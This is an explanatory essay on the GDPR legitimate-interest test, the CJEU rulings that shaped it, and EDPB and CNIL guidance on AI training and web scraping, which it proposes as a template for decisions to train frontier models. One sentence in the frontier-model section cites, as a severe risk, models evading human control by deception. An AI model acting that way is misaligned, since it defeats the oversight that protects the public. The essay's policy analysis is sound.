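# The legitimate-interest test of data protection law as a template for decisions to train frontier AI models

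## What is the legitimate-interest test, and which decisions could it govern?

The legitimate-interest test in European data protection law allows a company to use information about people without asking for their consent if the company has a legitimate reason, needs the information for that reason, and its interests are not outweighed by those of the people concerned. The test is in Article 6(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Companies rely on it for shop cameras, marketing emails and credit checks, and AI developers rely on it to collect web pages for training their models.

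One could ask the same three questions about the larger decision of whether a company should train a powerful new AI model at all, given what the model could do and the harm that might follow. No known law does this. The GDPR's test concerns personal data, and any wider use of it is a proposal by analogy.

### The vocabulary of data protection

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the *data subject*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on data protection, says in its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) that the Court of Justice of the European Union reads "any information" widely, to include opinions and assessments as well as facts. A phone number in a customer list is personal data, and so is a forum post that calls a named plumber dishonest.

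The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. *Processing* covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and sharing them.

A controller also needs a *legal basis*, which sets the GDPR apart from most rules that companies follow. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes a presumption that using personal data is illegal without a sound basis. The presumption has constitutional roots in Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which requires either consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Article 6(1) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), lists six bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests.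 Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks.

None of the six legal bases ranks above the others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board), in which the EU's data protection regulators agree on common guidance, adopted the final version of its guidelines on legitimate interest in November 2026. The Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) warn against keeping legitimate interest as a last resort, and against choosing it automatically because it looks less demanding than consent.

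### Three steps and a shop camera

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that a controller or a third party needs in order to pursue its "legitimate interests", unless the "interests or fundamental rights and freedoms of the data subject" outweigh those interests. The provision requires particular care when the data subject is a child. Lawyers read it as setting three conditions, all of which a controller must meet.

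Take a bookshop whose windows vandals have broken twice in a year. The owner wants a camera.

The first condition is the purpose step, which requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time of the processing. The law-firm network Ius Laboris, summarising the EDPB's guidance on cameras, gives serious past incidents and valuable goods on the premises as examples of concrete circumstances that make an interest present. The EDPB's short guide for organisations, *Video devices & data protection* (2026), rejects "property protection" as too vague and recommends something as specific as preventing theft in the warehouse.

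The next step is necessity, where the owner has to consider whether some less intrusive means, such as a fence or a guard, could reasonably protect the shop just as well. A milder measure that protects the shop only half as well does not rule the camera out. Necessity also limits how the owner uses the camera. In the Board's bookshop example, the owner may film the premises but in general not the neighbours or the street, since stopping vandals does not require watching passers-by. Keeping footage for a few days is often enough.

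A plan that passes the earlier steps can still fail the balancing step. The Board gives the example of a restaurant that wants cameras in its restrooms to check that they are tidy. The interest is genuine, and an owner could argue that nothing else works as well, but the guests' rights clearly outweigh it. Preventing accidents in the restroom is a weightier aim, but it fails too, because people there expect that nobody is watching them.

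The Board expects the controller to carry out this assessment, and to write it down, before the processing begins.

The purpose step examines an *interest*, which data protection lawyers distinguish from a purpose. An interest is the broader benefit that someone hopes to gain, and a purpose is the specific aim for which they process the data. The bookseller's interest is in an undamaged shop, and the purpose of the camera is to record who comes to the door at night. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2024*, version 1.0 (2024), gives the example of a company with an interest in promoting its products, which it advances by processing data for direct marketing. The lawyer Wery (2026) confirms in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the final version keeps the distinction and the example. Wery explains that the first step tests the interest, the second tests whether this particular processing serves it,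 and the third tests whether the consequences for people are acceptable in view of it. If a company treats its purpose as its interest, the second step becomes circular, because the company shows only that the processing is necessary for itself.

*One-stop-shop Case Digest* (McIntyre, 2026) reviewed 62 cross-border decisions by national regulators and five binding decisions by the Board. It found that lack of specificity was one of companies' most common failings. The Board commissioned the study but does not necessarily endorse it. In one case, an online media firm told its readers that it relied on legitimate interest to profile them and track their precise location, but it could not name the interest when the regulator asked.

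### The wider principle of proportionality

The three steps are a local version of a much more general idea. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions on which the EU and its member states may limit any fundamental right. A law must provide for the limitation, the limitation must respect the "essence" of the right, it must serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, and it must be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers commonly divide proportionality in this wide sense into three tests:

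- *suitability*: the measure can actually advance its aim;
- *necessity*: no milder measure would advance it as well;
- *proportionality in the strict sense*: the burden is not excessive compared with the gain.

The EDPS describes the last of these as a comparison between the seriousness of the interference and the importance of the objective. The Court of Justice has treated several things as signs of seriousness, including sensitive data, large-scale processing, the ability to draw precise conclusions about private lives, and the fact that people do not know about the processing.

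The GDPR's necessity and balancing steps correspond closely to the second and third tests. The regulation has no separate suitability step and does not need one, because data processing that does not serve a purpose cannot be necessary for it.

The two tests match less closely in other respects. A limitation under Article 52(1) must serve the general interest or protect other people's rights, whereas a company relying on Article 6(1)(f) may pursue its own advantage, and the Court of Justice has accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify. The Charter also protects a core of each right that no public benefit can override. Article 6(1)(f) mentions no such core, and on its face it allows everything to be weighed. This difference hardly matters for a bookshop camera, but it matters more if the weighing includes a small chance of a catastrophe.

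### What a decision to train consists of

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes danger in its definition, using the term for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose abilities could be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do.

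A *training run* is the process that produces such a model. The developer assembles a very large body of text, computer code and often images. Computers then repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, usually to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Later stages of training turn the result into something people can use. Because a run is expensive and needs planning, there is a definite moment before it starts when somebody could demand a justification.

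What people call "the decision to train" is really several choices, and the GDPR's test bears on them very unevenly.

| Choice | What the developer settles | Where the GDPR test bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | A new run, or continued use of existing models | Only if the run involves personal data |
| How large | Computing power, model size, and with them the likely jump in ability | The amount of personal data, not the amount of computing power |
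| On what data | Sources, filters, exclusions, use of synthetic data | Directly |
| When | Now, or after better safety methods or more evidence | Assessment before processing starts, with no view on whether the model itself should wait |
| With what safeguards | Tests during the run, conditions for stopping, security, limits on release | Measures that reduce the impact on data subjects |

Regulators already give detailed suggestions on the choice of data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, suggests measures such as setting precise collection criteria, filtering out certain categories of data, replacing real data with synthetic data, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. The ideas on size come from outside data protection law. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers avoid large jumps in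 capability between generations of models and assess risks before training as well as before release, practices they called nascent in 2023. They also proposed using a very large amount of computing power as an initial criterion for identifying the models that matter. Size is only a rough guide to what a training run will produce, however, because, as they conceded, better data and new algorithms can also raise performance.

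The choices also depend on one another. A developer might be unable to justify a very large training run this year with ordinary security, but able to justify a smaller run, or the same run after a year's work on safeguards. Anyone applying the test to training decisions would therefore have to assess a particular plan and its alternatives, much as someone applying the necessity step considers where the bookshop camera points and how long the owner keeps the footage.

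### Harm from the data and harm from the model

The GDPR requires a controller to justify using people's data, whereas the proposal would require a developer to justify the whole training run, in view of everything the model may do. For example, if a company trained a small model on leaked medical records, the model could do very little, but the patients would be gravely wronged and data protection law would apply in full. If a developer removed all personal data from a very capable model's training data but left in the chemistry, biology and computer code, the GDPR's test would not apply to the training, even though the model might help someone build a weapon.

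The two tests also cover different people. Data subjects are those whose information went into the model, while *affected people*, in the wider proposal, are all those the finished model could harm, including people who have never been online.

There is some overlap. A model that reproduces a person's home address on request does harm through its output, yet this is plainly a data protection matter. It is hard to argue that the GDPR's test already covers dangerous capabilities too, because the interests that can override the controller's under Article 6(1)(f) are those "which require protection of personal data". The data subjects in a web-scale dataset make up a large part of humanity and all have an interest in not dying in a pandemic, but safety from an engineered virus does not naturally belong among the interests the article describes.

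Pending reform would not change this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces member states' negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state expressly that companies may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI models. The article is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. If it passes, it would settle an argument about data but would not require developers to justify the model itself.

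### Why anyone would borrow the test

The analogy is attractive because data protection law makes the company justify its actions. A company may ordinarily build a new product unless some law forbids it, but it must be able to show that it was entitled to process personal data. The Board's 2024 draft cites the Court of Justice for the point that the controller bears the burden of proving that its processing is lawful. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a near-identical text. Its *What does Article 6(1)(f) say about legitimate interests?* tells companies that this basis "puts the onus on you" to weigh the interests, whereas the other bases presume that the interests already balance.

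The controller's burden is lighter than it first sounds. Processing is unlawful only where the data subject's interests override the controller's, so the test, read literally, favours the controller when the interests are evenly balanced. The controller also makes the first assessment. Wery reads the final guidelines to mean that regulators should not unduly substitute their own judgment where a company has acted reasonably.

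A harder problem is whether the burden of justification can be transferred to another field at all. In data protection, it is based on a right. According to the EDPS (2020) quick guide to necessity and proportionality, any processing of personal data limits the right to data protection. It therefore makes sense to demand reasons before any harm has occurred. Training a model does not in itself limit anyone's right in this way, but it creates a risk to people nobody could list. Anyone who wants to place the same burden on AI developers needs a separate argument for it.

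Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulation in general, not for this test, but their claims can support requiring developers to justify a training run before it starts. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. If they are right, a rule that only assigns blame after the damage may come too late. But a developer who cannot predict what a model will be able to do will also struggle to prove before training that its benefits will outweigh its harms.

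## What has the EU's highest court required at each step?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained the legitimate-interest test almost entirely in answers to national courts. A judge in Bucharest or Amsterdam who is hearing a dispute about cameras or membership lists suspends the case and asks the CJEU how to interpret the EU legislation. The CJEU answers, and the national judge applies that answer to the facts, so readers cannot tell from many of its rulings who won the case.

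Several of these rulings concern Article 7(f) of Directive 95/46, the 1995 law that the GDPR replaced. That article stated the test in almost the same words as the GDPR does, and the Court still relies on its rulings about the directive when it interprets the GDPR.

### Three conditions and a taxi door

The list of three conditions goes back to the CJEU's *Rīgas satiksme* (2017). In December 2012, a passenger in a stopped taxi in Riga opened the rear door into a passing trolleybus. The taxi's insurer refused to pay for the damage because the passenger rather than the driver had caused it. The trolleybus company decided to sue the passenger and asked the police for the passenger's name, identity document number and address. The police released only the name, and Latvia's Supreme Court asked whether Article 7(f) obliged the police to release the rest.

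The Court answered that Article 7(f) allows processing but does not require it. The police could disclose the data if Latvian law provided for it and the disclosure met all three conditions. The Court had "no doubt" that suing a person who has damaged your property is a legitimate interest. A name alone would not identify the passenger precisely enough for a lawsuit, so the company also needed the address or the document number. Age can matter in the balance, but the Court did not think that the passenger having been a minor at the time justified leaving the company unable to sue.

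The CJEU was generous to the company in this analysis, which takes up five short paragraphs. Latvia's data protection agency had pointed to two other ways to get the information, through the civil registry or a court order. The Latvian judges doubted that either would work, and the CJEU did not discuss them.

### Purpose: nearly any lawful interest

The CJEU showed in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (*KNLTB*, 2024) that the purpose step requires little. In 2018 the Dutch tennis association sold its members' data to two sponsors. A sports shop received names and addresses to post a leaflet. The country's largest gambling provider also received dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses, and passed them to call centres. After some members complained, the Dutch regulator fined the association €525,000.

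The regulator argued that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it as worth protecting. The association argued that any interest is legitimate unless it is against the law. The Court essentially agreed with the association. The GDPR does not define a legitimate interest, and recital 47, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, gives direct marketing as an example. An interest must be lawful but need not appear in any statute, so the sale of members' data to sponsors "could" qualify. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission had already criticised the Dutch position in 2020 and that the regulator lost a court case in 2022.

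An interest also has to be real. In *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), the owners' association of a Romanian apartment building had installed three cameras in the common areas. One owner, TK, objected that they violated his privacy. The association replied that vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift and that thieves had broken into several apartments. The Bucharest court asked the CJEU whether an interest has to be proven, and whether it has to be "present and effective" at the time of the processing.

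The Court held that the legitimate interest must be present and effective on the date of the data processing, and "must not be hypothetical". It added that this does not always require an earlier attack on people or property, so a building's owners need not wait for the first burglary. The Court did not have to decide how real a threat must be when there has been no earlier incident, because the building in this case had already suffered thefts.

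A company must also have disclosed its interest. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU's Grand Chamber considered Meta's practice of combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. Under the formal ruling, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, Meta could rely on legitimate interest only if it had told the users concerned which interest it was pursuing.

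The same judgment contains a rare example of an interest that failed at this step. Meta had claimed, among other interests, an interest in sharing information with law enforcement agencies to help prevent and prosecute crime. The Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim this as its own legitimate interest, because it is unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. If a statute requires the company to hand over data, it can rely on the separate legal basis for legal obligations.

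Somewhat oddly, making money from advertising space can be a legitimate interest, but fighting crime is not one for a social network. A company that justifies its processing by a benefit to society would have to connect that benefit with its own business or with the interests of identifiable others. In *Meta*, the German court had also listed "research and innovation for social good", but the Court declined to rule on that aim because the German court had not explained how it could justify collecting the data.

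Benefits to others can count. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), about a German credit information agency, the CJEU considered not only the agency's own profit but also the lenders who buy its reports and need to know whether a borrower is likely to repay. It also cited EU legislation that requires lenders to check consumers' creditworthiness, partly to keep the credit system working properly. The public benefit in that case was firmly grounded in legislation, and it was clear who benefited.

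### Necessity: strict words and a practical test

The Court's language is strictest at the necessity step. Limitations on data protection may apply only as far as is "strictly necessary", a rule that the Court traced in *Rīgas satiksme* to its own judgment in *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010). That case was about EU rules that put the names of people receiving farm subsidies on a public website, along with the amounts. Although openness about public money was a legitimate aim, the Court struck the rules down for individuals because the EU institutions had not properly considered publishing less, for instance by limiting publication according to the size or frequency of the payments.

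For private companies, the Court usually asks whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the purpose just as effectively, as in the bookshop example. It reads this test together with data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.

An earlier case, *Huber*, shows that effectiveness can matter. The CJEU (2008) considered a German central register of foreign nationals. Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent who had moved to Germany in 1996, wanted his entry deleted and pointed out that Germans had no equivalent register. The authorities relied on the legal basis for public tasks rather than legitimate interests, but both require processing to be "necessary". The Court held that this word has an independent meaning in EU law, which cannot vary between member states.

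Germany also had about 7,700 district registers of residents. The Court said that even if those registers contained all the relevant data, a central register could still be necessary if it made the application of residence law "more effective". A measure can therefore count as necessary even if the authorities could manage without it. How effective an alternative must be is disputed. According to the case note *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had described necessity in *Huber* as a search for the least restrictive measure.

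The Court allowed the register to hold only the data needed to apply the residence rules, and allowed access only to authorities with powers in that field. According to the CJEU's press release, *A centralised register of foreign nationals may contain only those data* (2008), storing data on EU citizens in the register for statistics or to fight crime was contrary to EU law. The same database was thus lawful for one use and unlawful for others, so a controller has to establish necessity for each purpose, including any it adds later.

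In the Romanian building case, the CJEU found several facts in the association's favour. The owners had first installed an intercom and a magnetic card system at the entrance, and the thefts had continued. The cameras covered only the common parts of the building and the approach to it. Even so, the Court wanted the association to consider whether it could film only at night or outside working hours, and whether it should blur areas that did not need watching. A controller has to answer such questions about the system's design even after showing that it needs some cameras.

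The tennis association sold its members' data without first trying a less intrusive option. The CJEU observed that the association could have told members about the plan and asked whether they wanted their details passed on. This might be the least intrusive option and might serve the association's interest equally well.

This suggestion is awkward for a legal basis that, as the Court had confirmed in *M5A-ScaraA*, does not require consent. If asking people were always a milder and equally effective alternative, almost no processing would pass. The Court avoided that conclusion by speaking only of "a sports federation such as the KNLTB" and leaving the Dutch judges to check whether asking would work as well. Commercially it probably would not, since some members would refuse and the sponsors would get a shorter list. The suggestion is most convincing where a controller already has everyone's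 address and could easily ask, unlike a company collecting text written by millions of strangers.

In *Mousse* (January 2025), the Court applied the necessity step to the collection of customers' titles. The French rail company SNCF Connect required people who bought tickets online to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", so that it could address them in the customary way. The Court said the company could instead use a polite form of address that does not depend on gender. It also held that customers' right to object to the processing afterwards has no bearing on whether the processing is necessary, so a company cannot justify unnecessary collection by offering an opt-out.

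### Balancing: what people could expect

In *M5A-ScaraA* the Court listed the main considerations on the data subject's side of the balance: how sensitive the data are, how the controller processes them, how many people have access to them and how, whether they were already public, and whether the data subjects could reasonably expect the processing. It set these against the protection of the residents' property, health and life.

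A company's commercial interest can satisfy the purpose step, but it carries little weight against a serious intrusion at the balancing step. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Court held that the search engine's economic interest alone could not justify so serious an interference with his rights. It also considered internet users' interest in finding information, which can prevail where, for example, the person plays a role in public life. Ten years later, in *KNLTB*, the Court cited the same judgment to show that a commercial interest may be legitimate.

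*Reasonable expectations* are the factor the Court has used most forcefully. The factor comes from recital 47 of the GDPR, under which people's interests may override the controller's, in particular where they do not reasonably expect the processing. It largely decided the question of personalised advertising in the CJEU's *Meta* judgment. Although Facebook is free and Meta funds it by selling targeted advertisements, the Court held that users cannot reasonably expect the company to process their data for such advertising without their consent. Their rights therefore overrode Meta's interest in the advertising that finances the network.

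The Court also pointed to the extent of the processing. The data were potentially unlimited, and Meta monitored a large part, if not almost all, of its users' online activity. This could make them feel that someone was continuously watching their private lives.

The judgment is less definite about *product improvement*, which is the part most relevant to AI because a company that trains a model on its users' data can describe this as improving a product. The Court accepted that making a product more efficient, and so more attractive, can be a legitimate interest and that processing may be necessary for it. But it found it "doubtful" that the interest could prevail in Meta's case, especially where the user was a child, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The Court did not ban processing for this purpose, and a company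 that used less data, affected people less and acted in a way they could foresee might get a different answer.

It is not very clear how to establish what people reasonably expect. In *Meta* the Court referred to no survey or other evidence of what Facebook users thought. The test also risks being circular, because a practice that becomes notorious may also become expected, and a company could then benefit from having ignored people's wishes for long enough. In *KNLTB* the Court partly guarded against this by asking what members could expect when they joined a club and gave it their details. Under that approach, later publicity about a practice does not help the company with data it already holds.

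The tennis case also shows that the balance can include harm beyond the loss of privacy. The Court noted that the gambling provider's calls might expose members to the risk of addiction. It had no finding that any member had become addicted, and said only that the processing could have harmful effects "in certain circumstances". A possible future harm could therefore count, although the interest weighed against it must not be hypothetical. The gambling risk still fell within what the GDPR protects because it came from the use of the members' own data.

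*SCHUFA* concerned how long a credit agency may keep data copied from a public register. German courts had released two people, UF and AB, from their remaining debts after insolvency. Entries about such releases stayed on the public insolvency register for six months, but SCHUFA copied them and kept the copies for three years, following a code of conduct that the credit agencies had drafted and the competent regulator had approved. When UF and AB asked for deletion, SCHUFA refused, and Hesse's data protection regulator found nothing unlawful.

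The CJEU acknowledged that reliable credit information reduces fraud and uncertainty, but it also found a serious interference with the two people's rights. A record of past insolvency counts against anyone who seeks credit and can make it much harder to meet basic needs. The release from debt is meant to let people return to economic life, and SCHUFA's practice threatened to defeat that aim. The German legislature had set a six-month limit for the public register, thereby deciding that the individual's interests prevail after that time. The Court concluded that the credit industry's interest could not justify keeping the data any longer.

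In *SCHUFA*, the Court also said that necessity and balancing "merge" when the question is how long to keep data, which complicates the sequence of steps. Deciding whether a shorter period would reasonably serve the lenders requires considering how much accuracy they should give up for the sake of the people on the list. The same difficulty may arise whenever the alternative is to do less of something rather than do it differently.

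### No balance fixed in advance by national law

Since the outcome depends so much on the facts, a member state might prefer to settle some questions by statute, as Spain did. Spanish law allowed companies to process data without consent for a legitimate interest only if the data appeared in one of a closed list of public sources: the electoral roll, telephone directories, lists of members of professional associations, newspapers, official bulletins and the media. Two trade associations, one for credit institutions and the other for online commerce and direct marketing, challenged the rule.

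In *Asociación Nacional de Establecimientos Financieros de Crédito (ASNEF) v Administración del Estado* (2011), the CJEU found the Spanish rule incompatible with the directive. The Court counted only two conditions at that time, treating the legitimate interest as part of necessity, and held that Spain could not add another. A state may issue guidelines on how to weigh the interests, but it may not exclude whole categories of data by "definitively prescribing" the result, with no room for a different result in a particular case. Spanish judges could still take into account that using unpublished data is the more serious intrusion, because the company then learns something about a person's private life that was not public.

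The trade associations could also rely on Article 7(f) directly before the Spanish courts. The judgment therefore helped companies against a national law that protected people more strictly than the EU rule did. The Court repeated the principle in *M5A-ScaraA*, and in *SCHUFA* it treated industry codes similarly, this time to the companies' disadvantage. A code of conduct that leads to a different result from Article 6(1)(f) cannot be considered in the balancing, even if a regulator has approved it.

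*ASNEF* is in some tension with the way the Court used Germany's six-month limit, which strongly influenced its decision in *SCHUFA*. But the German limit applied to the public register and not to private databases, and the Court itself decided what followed for SCHUFA. Still, the Court evidently does not object to firm rules as such, since its own rule bars every credit agency from keeping these entries after the register has deleted them, however useful they might be in an individual case.

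The Court's reasons in *ASNEF* were mostly about the single market. The directive was meant to give people equivalent protection across the EU and to let data move freely between countries, and neither would work if each state added its own conditions. The Court did not claim that case-by-case weighing produces better decisions than fixed rules, so anyone who adapts the test for training decisions would not have to keep the ban on added conditions.

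The EU legislature has decided some outcomes itself. It bans companies from processing sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. The Court read this ban strictly in *Meta*. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Earlier, in *GC and Others* (2019), the Court had applied the ban to search engines only within the limits of their responsibilities and powers.

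### Where cases are lost, and who decides them

Among these judgments, only Meta's law enforcement argument clearly failed at the purpose step. The necessity step has more often narrowed what a controller may do, to fewer fields in the German register and perhaps fewer hours of filming in Bucharest, but the farm subsidy rules and the compulsory "Monsieur" or "Madame" failed this step entirely. Large companies lost most clearly at the balancing step, in *Google Spain*, in *Meta* (on advertising) and in *SCHUFA*, where balancing had merged with necessity. These dozen or so judgments are not a representative sample, because they come from disputes that a national court found difficult enough to refer, and a company with an obviously unlawful plan may never get that far.

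The Court has left some national judges much more to decide than others. In *M5A-ScaraA* it formally left all three conditions to the Bucharest court, while remarking that the association seemed to have taken proportionality into account. In *KNLTB* the Dutch court also had to apply every condition itself, but the Court's hints pointed against the tennis association. The Court gave a final answer on Meta's advertising, but left the German judges to decide whether Facebook needed data from outside the network to keep the network secure, and to make the final assessment of product improvement. In *SCHUFA* it ruled out storage after six months, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the agency could keep its own copy during those months, when lenders could consult the public register themselves.

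Perhaps the Court rules outright when a practice affects everyone in much the same way, but not when the answer depends on local facts. It has not stated this principle, and a company planning something new cannot easily predict whether the Court will rule outright.

The CJEU also held in *SCHUFA* that national courts must be able to examine all the facts and law behind a regulator's decision on a complaint, although the regulator keeps some discretion over which remedy to use. It rejected the Hesse regulator's argument that a court should check only whether the regulator had handled the complaint properly and told the complainants the result. So even if a regulator finds that a company has balanced the interests correctly, the people whose data are at stake can ask a judge to weigh those interests again.

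## How do regulators apply the three steps to AI training?

None of the judgments above concerned the training of an AI model, and for some time national regulators had no common view of how the legitimate-interest test applies to it. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator, which is the lead supervisor of several global technology companies in the EU, asked the EDPB for one. That December the EDPB published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides regulators on what to look for when a company claims a legitimate interest in developing or using a model. The opinion did not rule on any company's case.

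### The Board's method

For the purpose step, the Board requires, as usual, that the interest be lawful, precise and real. Its examples of interests that could qualify are developing a chatbot to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. It has since accepted that the developer of a general-purpose model can state an interest before deciding exactly how the model will be used.

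The interest must be lawful, which can exclude some systems at the outset. The Board cites the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI, which bans certain manipulative systems. A company that wanted to build one would presumably have no legitimate interest to weigh.

Training on personal data fails the necessity step if a model trained without them would also achieve the company's purpose. The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data but gives no figure for how much is too much.

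The Board also leaves some doubt about how good the less intrusive alternative has to be. It asks in its main text whether the alternative would work "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes the Advocate General in *Huber*, who thought it enough for the alternative to "perform adequately", although the Court itself was more lenient towards the German register. Suppose a developer could train a chatbot on half as many forum posts and get a slightly worse result that was still good enough for its users. The developer would not need the other half under the Advocate General's standard, but probably would under the one in the main text.

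At the balancing step, the Board looks at the nature of the data, the context, and the further consequences for the people concerned. Financial and location data weigh heavily, even though the GDPR does not class them as sensitive. The context includes how many people are in the dataset, how much it contains about each of them, whether they are children, and whether the company combines it with other data. The Board says that web scraping without sufficient safeguards can affect people significantly, because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people.

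Reasonable expectations matter here as they did in *Meta*. A company cannot establish them just by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. The EDPB wants regulators to consider whether people published the data themselves, on what kind of site and with which privacy settings, and whether they know that the data are online. Private messages are an extreme case. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), training a model on them is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR. The Commission did not say which step such training fails, but it did point out that people who write to an AI agent's user probably do not know that the agent can read their messages.

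If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can add *mitigating measures* and weigh again. It might replace real names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones, let anyone opt out without giving a reason, or wait between collecting the data and using it so that people have time to object. It could also let people report when the model reproduces their data. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway do not count as mitigation. Since the company can keep adding measures, a negative result at this step usually rules out a particular plan, and the company can return with a better one.

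### Harms and benefits beyond privacy

The EDPB lists many more possible harms than one might expect from a data protection body. If companies scrape everything, people may feel watched and censor themselves. A model that screens job applications may discriminate or keep someone out of work. A model that recommends unsuitable content may damage a vulnerable person's mental health, and people may use a model maliciously and threaten others' safety. The EDPB says regulators may therefore check whether a developer has taken measures against misuse such as deepfakes, disinformation, phishing and manipulative AI agents.

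Benefits count too. A model may help to identify harmful content online, or give people better access to information, education or healthcare.

France's regulator, the CNIL, goes further in the recommendations on AI development that it completed in 2025. One of them, published in English as *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), tells developers to take account of "serious ethical risks" to society as a whole, including malicious use that endangers people's safety and disinformation that undermines democracy. Developers must consider some of these risks during training, because safeguards are needed from the design phase onwards. The CNIL also notes that a model can produce false and damaging content about a real person whose data were never in the training set.

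In the balancing step, the CNIL says that the developer's interest is more likely to prevail when the expected benefits are greater, including benefits to users and the public. One example it gives is a speech recognition system that helps people with disabilities fill in official forms. A precisely defined interest carries more weight than a vague one because one can check whether its benefits are real.

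Regulators' use of the test goes some way towards judging the model itself. In its 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB describes an organisation that collects public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. Under the draft, the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest if it does nothing to protect the recordings or to limit malicious reuse. Whether it may collect the data at all therefore depends partly on what people might do with the finished product.

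But the Board still treats these harms as harms to data subjects. It tells regulators to distinguish between people whose data are in the training set and people whose data the model processes later. A hospital patient harmed by ransomware that criminals wrote with a model might belong to neither group, or to the first only by accident. The Board's account of harm to work is also narrow, since it considers job applicants whom a model rejects but does not mention employees whom a model replaces.

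The Board also does not explain how to compare consequences as different as a small chance of a disaster and a modest convenience for millions of users. It sensibly asks regulators to consider how likely and how severe each consequence is, but gives no method for weighing them against each other. A data protection regulator that took the whole list seriously could ask a developer searching questions about misuse, but it would have little guidance on what to do with the answers.

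### Scraping the web

On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026* on web scraping, which deal with private organisations that train generative AI on data from other people's websites. The consultation closed on 30 October, and by mid-November the EDPB had still published only the first version. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) did not expect a final text before the end of the year. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts small changes at most.

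The EDPB distinguishes between targeted and untargeted scraping. In targeted scraping, the organisation sets criteria, such as collecting only pages in a certain language or on a certain topic. In untargeted scraping, the program follows every link it finds, so a short list of addresses can grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the organisation has only a limited idea of what it is collecting. The EDPB does not forbid untargeted scraping, but it says that narrower criteria "may be crucial" for passing the necessity step.

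The Board suggests replacing personal data with synthetic data, which are artificially generated records, but the CNIL warns that these are not always anonymous. The Board also wants developers to filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and to avoid sites that mainly children use.

Many websites signal that they do not want to be scraped, either with robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated programs should not visit, or with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to admit only humans. In 2024 the Board listed respecting these signals as a possible mitigating measure, while noting that some of the listed measures might be compulsory in a given case. Its 2026 draft places the exclusion of these sites under data minimisation, which binds every controller. This affects the balancing test because measures the law already requires do not count as extra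 mitigation.

The same signals affect what people can expect. In one of the Board's examples, someone who uploads data to a freely accessible platform can reasonably expect AI developers to collect it, because the platform does not prohibit scraping and warns users that it may happen. People cannot reasonably expect this when a platform blocks scrapers and says that it does not allow AI training. The CNIL's general rule is that developers cannot claim that people expected the collection if they do not exclude sites whose operators object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA.

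A rule based on robots.txt files is workable because a program can read such a file, and it cannot tell what each user wants. But the website's owner writes the file, and many users have never heard of it. The rule also does little for people described in text that someone else wrote. For example, a plumber whom a stranger called dishonest on a forum did not choose the forum and may not know that the post exists.

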